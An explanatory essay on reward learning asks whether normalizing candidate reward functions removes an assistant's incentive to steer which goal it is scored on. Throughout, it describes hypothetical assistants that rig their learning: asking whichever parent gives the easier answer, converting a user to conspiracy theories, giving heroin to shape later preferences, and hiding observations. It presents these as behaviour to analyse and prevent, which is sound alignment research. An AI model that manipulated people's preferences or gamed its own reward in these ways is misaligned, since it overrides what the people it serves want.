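# Normalizing candidate reward functions so that an assistant gains nothing by steering between them

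## Background: an assistant unsure what a person wants

In reward learning, an area of artificial intelligence research, a system infers its goal from evidence about people, such as their choices, corrections or answers to questions, instead of receiving the goal from a programmer. Researchers took this approach because goals are hard to write down. A designer starts with a simple scoring rule, the system finds an easy way to score well that nobody intended, and the designer patches the rule and tries again.

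An assistant often learns what a person wants before acting on it. One that serves the same person over a long time has to learn and act at once, so its actions can affect what it learns. If some goals are easier to satisfy than others, the assistant scores higher by its own measure when the person turns out to want something easy. This gives it an incentive to steer, meaning to act in ways that change which goal it is scored on.

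The strength of the incentive to steer depends on the numbers attached to each goal, which are partly arbitrary. One goal may look easier than another only because someone scored it out of 100 and the other out of 10. A normalization is a rule for choosing the unit and zero point of each scoring rule so that several can be compared or added. Philosophers studying moral uncertainty and voting theorists have proposed several such rules for other purposes. Whether any of them also removes the incentive to steer is a separate question, and answering it requires precise definitions.

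### The banker and the doctor

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor, may ask either the mother or the father, and takes the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to a banker, so the banker's goal yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother to get the higher reward, and so picks the answer in advance while appearing to seek advice.

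A history h is a complete record of actions and observations. The story has four possible histories, since there are two parents and two answers. A reward function R assigns a number R(h) to each history, with higher numbers meaning better histories. A policy π is a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The same policy can lead to different histories by chance, so its expected value under R is the average of R(h), weighted by the probability P(h | π) of each history.

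A reward hypothesis is one candidate for the reward function that the person holds or will come to hold; here the candidates are R_B for banker and R_D for doctor. A learning process turns a history into probabilities over the hypotheses, written P(R | h). The child's learning process is very simple: after hearing "banker", R_B has probability 1. Put together, these give the value that the assistant maximizes:

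V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

For each history, the inner sum averages the scores that the hypotheses give it, weighted by the probabilities that the same history has produced. The outer sum then averages over histories. Asking the mother has the value 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10, and asking the father has the value 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1. Steering is possible because the formula uses the history both as the thing to be scored and as the evidence about how to score it. If the parents always agree, the child cannot steer, because asking either one only uncovers a fact that the child cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. They call a process riggable when the choice of action can shift the expected reward function, as it does when the parents are known to disagree.

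### What preferences fix, and what they leave open

The usual way to put numbers such as 10 and 1 on preferences is to look at choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one offers the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and finds the odds at which the traveller likes the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

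The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the traveller makes exactly the same choices among all lotteries, because the new numbers are four times the old ones plus one. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The ratio of one gap to another is what carries meaning. In the ice-cream example of Arbital's *Utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla, and it stays 60% after any such change.

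Two people with identical preferences over every lottery may therefore still differ in how much is at stake for them. One traveller might be delighted to go to Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option, even though they would make the same choices.

Reward functions for tasks with many steps have the same freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what can be learned about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. Preferences between lotteries over whole courses of events determine the total reward only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

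Choices that include mistakes seem to reveal more about the size of rewards than flawless choices do. Suppose a person sometimes picks the worse of two courses of events, and does so more often when the two are close in value. In the standard model of such mistakes, the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing the second course is exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the two total rewards and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Skalse and colleagues show that the frequency of mistakes then reveals the sizes of the gaps between rewards, while flawless choices reveal only their order. But β and G enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the frequencies unchanged. The unit of reward therefore comes from the value of β that the analyst assumed. Comparing two reward hypotheses in this unit means assuming that the person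 would be equally prone to mistakes under both. The method also depends on the exact form of the noise, which people rarely follow exactly.

The 10 and the 1 therefore look less solid. In the story as told, R_B gives 10 to all four histories and R_D gives 1 to all four, so neither function prefers any history to another, and the gap between them depends only on where each has its zero. In a richer version, the child walks about a grid on which reaching a pile of money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under either function. These numbers carry some information, because the money is worth 100 turns of walking and the stethoscope only 10. Still, if the whole banker function were divided by ten, the money would be worth 1 and each turn would subtract 0.01, and a child certain of becoming a banker would behave just as before.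 The shared penalty of 0.1 puts the two functions on a common scale only if a turn of walking is equally bad for a banker and for a doctor, which is the kind of comparison in doubt.

### Adding two reward functions

An assistant needs to put reward functions on a common scale only when it has to combine them. In the following case, the option set consists of four plans, and two reward hypotheses rank them in opposite orders.

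| Plan | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 9 | −3 |
| x | −1 | −1 |
| y | −3 | 1 |
| z | −5 | 3 |

Hypothesis 1 has one plan far ahead of the rest, while hypothesis 2 spaces the plans evenly. If the assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and no more evidence will arrive, plan w has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3 and each of the other plans has −1, so w is best. Tripling every number under hypothesis 2 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the four expected values become 0, −2, 0 and 2, and z is best. Adding the columns as they stand assumes that a point matters equally under both hypotheses, which can't be determined from either set of preferences. Every such sum therefore involves some normalization, even if nobody chose it.

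The halves in this sum were probabilities, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were weights for a person who cares about both things equally. As long as it will learn nothing more, an assistant that gives equal probability to R₁ and R₂ acts exactly like one certain of the single function 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. It also acts like one that gives equal probability to 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, since these have the same average. Changing a reward function's unit can also have the same effect as changing its probability. Tripling the rewards under hypothesis 2 affected the choice of plan in the same way as raising its probability from 1/2 to 3/4 would have.

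This equivalence no longer holds once the assistant can learn. Suppose the person will announce which hypothesis is true before the assistant has to commit. The assistant can then follow w under one hypothesis and z under the other, so it expects a reward of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 instead of 3. The announcement is worth nothing to an assistant with fixed weights, because it has no uncertainty to resolve.

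### Changing an estimate and changing a person

The formula for V doesn't specify what the probabilities P(R | h) refer to. They may describe the assistant's beliefs about a goal the person already has, or which goal the person will have by the end. An assistant can influence either, and the two kinds of influence cause different harms.

An assistance game is a standard model of an assistant that is unsure what a person wants. A human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment in pursuit of the human's goal, which never changes and which only the human observes. The robot assigns probabilities to the candidate goals and updates them after each human action. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the two build with blocks, and the human has one of two Tetris shapes in mind. The robot may influence the human a good deal, and so change its own estimate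 of the goal, without changing the goal itself. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that improve their estimate by steering a person into situations where the person's next move reveals the goal. A robot could also avoid those situations, or ask whoever will give the convenient answer. A person who wants to be a doctor would then get help becoming a banker, while the robot's own score looked excellent.

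*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies assistants that change the person they help. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to a diet. It therefore soothes her, and she goes on eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. No estimate is wrong at the end, but whether anything else has gone wrong depends on how much authority Alice's earlier wishes have over her later ones.

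The choice of unit also matters here. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant may show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure would lead him to rate them at 100. Over three steps, an assistant that adds up the rating Bob gives at each step gets 30 by doing nothing and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. Multiplying all of the present Bob's ratings by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but converting him then yields −800, against 300 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether a person's selves at different times can be compared. They add that if each Bob could set his own ratings in reply to the other's, both would keep scaling them up without end.

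The numbers also don't show whether a change is for the better. The same values, with the same effects of each action, fit Diana, a tired woman whose digital trainer nudges her off the couch. She dislikes the nudges beforehand and is glad of them once she is moving. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of Bob's assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under some baseline, then capping both the total divergence and the divergence at each step. This avoids scoring the end state.

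In practice, it can be hard to tell a change in what a person wants from a change in the assistant's estimate of it. Current reward learning methods pick up passing moods and mistaken beliefs along with preferences, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, so what looks like a new goal may be an old goal plus a false belief about health. The distinction still matters for judging any remedy, because a common scale might leave an assistant with nothing to gain from changing Bob's goals but could not settle whether it should serve his earlier goals or his later ones.

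### The assistant's stake

In the four-plan example, the assistant has a reason to steer if its own actions decide which hypothesis ends up counting. Its best attainable value, the highest expected score it can still reach, is 9 under hypothesis 1 and 3 under hypothesis 2, so steering towards hypothesis 1 gains 6 points. Adding 10 to every value under hypothesis 2 again alters no preference, but it raises the best attainable value there to 13, and the assistant now gains 4 points by steering towards hypothesis 2 instead. When the probabilities were fixed, an added constant raised the scores of all four plans equally and didn't affect the choice. Here it does, because the assistant receives the constant only if hypothesis 2 ends up counting.

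*Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* makes the general point that an AI set to maximize whichever function a human agrees to will favour agreement on the function it can most easily score highly on. Shifting or rescaling the functions changes which one that is. In the career story, adding 9 to the doctor function makes the child indifferent, because both parents then lead to 10. But the child has nothing left to decide once a parent has answered, whereas an assistant usually has several plans open, may have to commit to one before the answer comes, and may close off others in the meantime. Is there a choice of units and zero points under which such an assistant has no stake in which hypothesis is accepted?

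## Proofs about when steering pays

Normalization changes only the scores, whereas the proofs by Armstrong and colleagues are mainly about the learning process. They show which learning processes an assistant can steer.

### The function learned at the end

The full model adds uncertainty about the environment to the formula for V. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each action, and a prior ξ gives the assistant's initial probability for each environment. The career story has four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, named for the mother's answer and then the father's. The only change to the formula is that the probability of a history becomes P(h | π, ξ). V is the expected reward under whichever function the assistant has learned by the end, so the reward for an early action depends on what the assistant learns later. Armstrong's earlier *Reward function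 learning* (2018) describes a robot that can cook or wash, with levers that decide which of the two counts. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas before its goal is settled and then go and push the lever that makes cooking its goal, a trip that produces nothing and serves only to make the pizzas count.

The inner sum of V defines a single ordinary reward function, R*(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h), which scores each history by the goals that history leads to. The robot with the lever maximizes R* perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from R* alone whether the learning process behind it is bad, so they define the fault as a property of the process.

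### One learning rule under three priors

A learning process is uninfluenceable if each environment has its own fixed probabilities over reward functions, P(R | μ), and the assistant's probabilities come entirely from its beliefs about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Unriggability is a weaker condition than uninfluenceability. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R be the average of the reward functions after history h, which is itself a reward function. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because, although observations may change an assistant's beliefs about its environment, its expected future beliefs equal its present ones whatever it does.

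The child adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. Whether this learning rule is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, 1/4 each | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
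| BD for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

When all four environments are equally likely, the child cannot push the result in a chosen direction, but it still affects the result. Suppose instead that each environment determined the right career. When the mother says "banker", the environment is BB or BD and R_B is certain, so R_B must have probability 1 in BD. When the father says "doctor", the environment is BD or DD and R_D is certain, so R_D must also have probability 1 in BD. These cannot both be true, so when the parents disagree, no fact about the family determines the career. The child determines it by choosing whom to ask, without knowing which career will result.

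The rule was the same in all three rows, and only the child's knowledge differed. *Reward function learning* illustrates the consequence with a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The process is unriggable while the robot doesn't know what either will say, but becomes riggable once it knows what one of them will say. An assistant's learning process can therefore become riggable as the assistant gets better at predicting people, even if the rule stays the same.

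*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a related test, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. In an uninfluenceable process, no path runs from the assistant's actions to the reward function. The diagram contains no numbers, so a missing path rules out the incentive however the reward functions are scaled. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers.

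### How much unriggability guarantees

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function e(h) after every history h. The set of all deterministic environments, in which each series of actions has one fixed result, is always large enough. The formula for V depends on the learning process only through e(h), so an assistant behaves the same with either process.

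With four equally likely environments, the construction gives BB the function 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, gives DD the function 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B, and gives the two environments with disagreeing parents an even mixture of R_B and R_D. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and averaging their functions yields exactly R_B, as the child's rule requires. Other assignments also work, such as 2R_B for BB, 2R_D for DD and zero for the rest, but neither this assignment nor the first is a plausible account of what the child ought to become.

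The environments can be as artificial as the functions. Suppose both parents write down their answers, and the child chooses whose answer will count before seeing both. Once the child has seen them, it knows the true environment, so BD would have to settle on R_B if the child chose the mother and on R_D if it chose the father. To avoid this, the construction adds twelve impossible environments, in which choosing a parent changes what the parents have already written. The theorem therefore shows that the child behaves as if it were discovering a fact, but that fact may be about an impossible environment.

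A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that an agent can still gain by steering when the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays White, and its reward function R_W gives 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays Black with the reward function 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But pressing it means the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. An agent that would win four games in ten gets 0.4 on average if it leaves the switch alone and close to 1 if it presses it.

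Unriggability constrains only the average over the two goals. The agent profits by changing which goal goes with which side, and this does not change the average. Normalizing over the results of the game does not help, because both functions already run from 0 to 1. The gain depends on how much of that range the agent can reach from its own side of the board.

Uninfluenceable processes avoid this trick, but they can still be bad. *Reward function learning* gives as examples a process that never learns anything, one that consults the infant, and one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite. Most processes that rely on human feedback are influenceable, since the assistant's actions affect the feedback, and Armstrong suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable if the process has other advantages.

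### Losing by every measure

Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy does this when another policy is sure to give a better result under every reward function the process could end with. This can happen to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", if asking the mother subtracts 1 from both reward functions.

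| Choice | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Function the child then learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Asking the father is one point better under either function. But the child asks the mother, because that scores 9 under the banker's function, while asking the father scores 1 under the doctor's. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives another case with the same structure. An assistant can give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives the heroin, the person's ecstasy will lead it to adopt a function that awards 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a function that awards −1 for giving and 1 for asking. Both functions favour asking by two points, but the assistant gives the heroin because doing so earns it 5 rather than 1.

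Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. An optimal policy for a riggable process may or may not do so, depending on the values its reward functions assign. Their Theorem 7 states that a learning process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling makes the assistant's optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling σ replaces each reward function R with another, σ(R), and preserves mixtures. For example, the function halfway between R and R′ goes to the function halfway between σ(R) and σ(R′).

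If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The proof constructs a relabelling σ under which every reward function gives a′ one point more than a, and gives 0 to any history that contains neither action. Specifically, σ(R₁) gives 1 to a and 2 to a′, while σ(R₂) gives −1 to a and 0 to a′. An assistant that takes a is scored by σ(R₁) and gets 1, while one that takes a′ is scored by σ(R₂) and gets 0. The assistant therefore takes a, although every relabelled function rates a′ higher. Conversely, an affine relabelling of an unriggable process is still unriggable, so it never leads to a sacrifice.

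### Normalization as relabelling

A normalization is also a relabelling, since it replaces each reward function with another. It may change a function's unit and zero point but must keep its preferences, whereas the relabelling in Theorem 7 may overwrite them. The proof is still relevant to scale. On the two branches that matter, the relabelled functions all have the same preferences and differ only by a constant, so a bad choice of zero points is enough to create the fault.

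The theorem leaves open whether a good choice of normalization can remove it. In the penalty example, range normalization does. R_B and R_D differ only by a constant there, so it turns both into the same function, with 0 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, and the child asks the father. This case is easy because there was nothing to learn. Hypotheses with different preferences remain different after any normalization, so a process that can be pushed from one to the other remains riggable. Normalization could at most remove the assistant's reason to push.

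With three hypotheses, normalization can make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose that an assistant will carry out one of three plans, that R₁ scores the plans 1, 0 and 0, that R₂ scores them 0, 1 and 0, and that R₃ is their average, with scores of ½, ½ and 0. One action makes R₃ the reward function. The other selects R₁ or R₂ by a fair coin flip and shows the assistant the result. The expected function is R₃ either way, so the process is unriggable. Range normalization leaves R₁ and R₂ unchanged but doubles R₃ to 1, 1 and 0, so the two actions now lead to different expected functions and the process is riggable. But normalization also removes the assistant's incentive to prefer the second action. Before, the assistant could expect ½ from the first action and 1 from the second, and afterwards it can expect 1 from both. Testing for riggability therefore can't replace calculating what the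 assistant stands to gain.

### When the person really changes

Carroll and colleagues build a separate model for a person whose goals change. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state of the world. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. Given the current world state s, cognitive state θ and action a, a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′.

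Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because he now wants never to see conspiracy theories, but once converted he would always want to see them. Normalization can't resolve this, because rescaling the reward functions doesn't change what Bob wants before or after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to turn the reward functions into one objective, and the formulas show which ones depend on the functions' scale.

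| Objective | Function that scores each step | Scale choices that matter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one held at that step | Units and zero points | Pays for changing people into generous raters |
| Final reward | The one held at the end | Units and zero points | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The one held at the start | None | Can lock in early preferences |
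| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held if the assistant had done nothing | Units | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The one held at that step, with no influence allowed | Units | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | The present one, looking one step ahead | None | Less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged | One function chosen as correct | None | Someone has to choose it |
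| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with doing nothing | None | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Adding a constant to a reward function does not affect which policy is best under the natural-shifts and constrained objectives, because the assistant cannot change how often each function is used for scoring. The final-reward objective is Armstrong's V with all the probability on the function that the person ends up holding, and it creates the strongest incentive to steer. Even with one step left, the assistant earns 100 by converting Bob, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

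Carroll and colleagues prove that, for the real-time objective and under fairly weak conditions, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, and an action switches them permanently from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the switch can exceed the best average without it, then every optimal policy for a sufficiently long period makes the switch, because the gains at later steps eventually outweigh any one-time loss from switching. But this condition compares averages under two different reward functions, so adding a constant to one of them can change the result. For example, subtracting 91 from all of the converted Bob's ratings leaves his preferences unchanged but cuts his 100 to 9. That is less than the 10 per step for leaving him alone, so the assistant no longer has a reason to convert him.

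Avoiding the comparison between reward functions creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it, although as a poet he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant has a reason to change him even though it uses only one reward function and has no scales to reconcile. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function, and if no other such policy scores higher under one function without scoring lower under another. It needs no exchange rate between the two Bobs' reward functions. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, and where several policies pass, it doesn't choose among them.

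Later work questions whether people already have a preference before the assistant asks about it. *Constructive Alignment* draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often form preferences while answering. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the probabilities are identical, and their preferences shift when they price options instead of choosing between them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to use this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains systems on people's comparisons of behaviour. Small interface changes altered how people expressed their preferences, although some shifts were statistically significant only in certain settings, including one under an intervention meant to promote a different way of judging.

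In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, Armstrong argues that a question about preferences can inform the assistant, teach the person something about themselves and create preferences they did not have, and that these effects can't be cleanly separated. This is a problem for the definition of uninfluenceable, which requires a fact that the question does not create. If Armstrong is right, almost any assistant that asks questions has some influence, and how much it stands to gain or lose from the answers matters more.

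### Does an assistance game rule out rigging?

An assistance game assumes this difficulty away, since the person's goal is fixed from the start. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an optimal policy in such a game cannot rig its learning process. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, quotes his argument and replies to it. In an assistance game, the value of a policy is

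V(π) = Σ_R P(R) · Σ_h P(h | π, R) · R(h)

The prior P(R) is outside the sum over histories, so no action can change it. Bayes' rule turns this expression into the same form as Armstrong's V, but P(R | h) is then the probability that a fully informed reasoner would assign after seeing h. Under every policy, the expected value of this probability equals the prior, a property called conservation of expected evidence. No action can therefore predictably raise the probability of an easy goal.

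This changes the child's behaviour in the penalty example. A child who already knows what each parent will say learns nothing by hearing it, so both careers keep a probability of 1/2. Asking the mother is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child asks the father. Because the probabilities are fixed, changing a reward function's zero point doesn't affect the child's choice, though changing its units still can.

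Shah traces rigging to a system in which an estimator turns the person's behaviour into probabilities by a fixed rule, and an actor with more information about the world maximizes whatever reward the estimator finally outputs. The actor can predict that a person given heroin will ask for more, and that the estimator will infer from this that the person likes heroin. Shah proposes training the whole system to maximize expected reward under the prior, so that at the optimum the estimator has all the information the actor has.

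Armstrong replies that a fixed goal excludes less than it seems to. He imagines an AI that waits for a person to say whether they want cake or death, and that finds death easier to supply. Let I_cake be 1 if the person says "cake" and 0 otherwise, and define I_death in the same way. Tricking the person into saying "death" is then the best way to maximize the single fixed function

R* = I_cake · R_cake + I_death · R_death

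Some legitimate preferences have this form. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it, and an assistant that knows the operation would help has a reason to talk them into consenting. If the prior includes functions of this kind, an assistant can update its beliefs perfectly and still act just like one that rigs its learning. Normalizing the hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies all of R* by the same factor and leaves the ratio between the reward for cake and the reward for death unchanged.

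Armstrong's other objection concerns how behaviour reveals goals. Suppose people refuse heroin if asked beforehand but say yes if asked after receiving it. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function must find one that fits both answers, such as a function that rewards heroin only for people who were given it before being asked. Forcing heroin on people is then the best policy for both the estimator and the actor, without any deception between them. To avoid this, the AI needs what Armstrong calls bridging assumptions, which specify what counts as evidence of a preference. For example, a diner who keeps returning to a restaurant probably likes the food, but not if the diner owes money to the owner, who is a mobster.

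Shah accepted most of this, and Armstrong added a note saying he had misunderstood Shah. Shah had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to that game's own prior. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule would lead to bad behaviour, and that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" people who acquire new preferences, such as someone who learns to love strawberries. Armstrong's last point was that a riggable process can be mistaken for a sound one. For example, an AI can choose the result of "Start at 50–50 between cake and death and believe what the programmer says" by influencing the programmer, even though the process sounds like a prior with an update rule.

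Shah is right on the narrow point, and his argument removes a whole source of steering, including all steering that depends on zero points. The argument requires the assistant to have a correct account of how people's behaviour depends on their goals. In Armstrong's examples, the bad behaviour arises from the assistant's account of that relationship.

Optimal play in an assistance game is also not always transparent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither side sees everything, and proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes take actions that reduce what the person observes, even when an otherwise equivalent action would not. It may do so to pass on private information that matters more. If the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may hide something to learn their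 preferences from what they then choose. It may also hide information from someone who makes more mistakes when they have all of it. None of this is rigging, because the goal stays fixed throughout, but a person watching might find it hard to tell the difference.

Shah's guarantee applies to optimal policies, which are hard to find. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant in a game with about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used around ten or fewer reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that such methods work well in practice but have no proof of optimal play, and that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general. An assistant trained this way may still have an estimator that lags behind its actor, and Shah expects rigging when this happens.

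## Range and variance scales: test cases and axioms

Calculating what an assistant gains by steering requires a common scale for its reward hypotheses. Philosophers needed one earlier to compare moral theories, which have no common unit. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting it is wrong on the average view, but rejecting it is wrong on the total view because total wellbeing would double. Someone unsure which view is correct might want to weight each wrong by the probability of the corresponding view, but neither theory provides a way to compare how serious the two wrongs are.

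Economists have the same difficulty when they add up the preferences of different people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) treats the two problems as one. It studies rules that rescale each theory's values so that a chosen measure of their spread is the same for every theory.

### Six measures of spread

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the values of n options under one hypothesis, with mean m and median d, and let abs denote absolute value. Each scale divides all the values by one of the quantities below. The numbers come from the four-plan example, in which plans w, x, y and z have values 9, −1, −3 and −5 under hypothesis 1, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 under hypothesis 2.

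| Scale | Quantity made equal | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Best plan at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | 14 | 6 | w and z tie |
| Max-mean | max u − m | 9 | 3 | z |
| Mean-min | m − min u | 5 | 3 | w |
| Variance | Standard deviation, √((1/n) Σ (uᵢ − m)²) | 5.39 | 2.24 | z |
| Mean absolute difference | (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(uᵢ − uⱼ) | 5.5 | 2.5 | w |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | (1/n) Σ abs(uᵢ − d) | 4 | 2 | w |

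The scales lead to different choices even in this small case. Range scaling produces a tie because w is best under hypothesis 1 and worst under hypothesis 2, while z is the reverse. Two such plans always tie at even odds, regardless of how the other plans score. The other scales also depend on the scores of the plans in between.

By convention, range scaling sets the worst option to zero, while variance scaling sets the mean to zero. This difference matters only if the assistant can steer between reward functions. A hypothesis that assigns every option the same value has no spread to divide by, and every method leaves it unchanged.

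### Equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range scaling for moral theories in 2000, calling it the "principle of equity among moral theories". In each situation, the principle treats the best available action as equally right under every theory, and does the same for the worst. Lockhart compared this to an election, in which every qualified voter counts equally however strongly they feel.

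In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen had already objected to applying the same rule to people. He argued that one could just as well set each person's worst alternative to 0 and make the values of all the alternatives sum to 1, which amounts to mean-min scaling when everyone ranks the same number of alternatives. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why one should equalize the maximum and the minimum instead of the maximum and the mean. He also doubted that fairness was relevant, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, he argued, an accurate comparison should reflect that.

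MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, agree with Sepielli about cases where theories can really be compared. But they think some theories have no true exchange rate, and a person torn between them still has to act. For such cases they defend a principle of equal say: equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions. If we scale average and total utilitarianism to agree about worlds containing one person, the total view decides almost everything in a world of billions. If we scale them to agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view does. Either choice gives one theory more influence regardless of its merits.

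Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first test the scales on theories of different shapes. A top-heavy theory puts most options close together near the top and a few far below, and a bottom-heavy theory does the reverse. With ten options, a top-heavy theory might give nine of them 0 and the tenth −10, while its bottom-heavy mirror image gives nine of them 0 and the tenth 10. The distance from mean to maximum is 1 in the first theory and 9 in the second, so after max-mean scaling the one very bad option counts nine times as much as the one very good option. Mean-min scaling has the opposite bias. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat mirror images differently, so they reject both scales.

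Range scaling passes this test but has trouble with two other kinds of theory. A bipolar theory sorts nearly all options into two levels, such as forbidden and permitted. An outlier theory gives most options similar values and a few options extreme ones. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying.

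Suppose the lie would save four people, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Range scaling over all possible options sets the gap between lying and not lying at 1 under the absolutist view. Under utilitarianism, the four lives are worth 4 / (2 × 10¹⁰), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. After both sides are weighted by credence, the case against lying is about 50 million times stronger than the case for it. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, Sophie would still have to tell the truth with only 0.000001% credence in absolutism.

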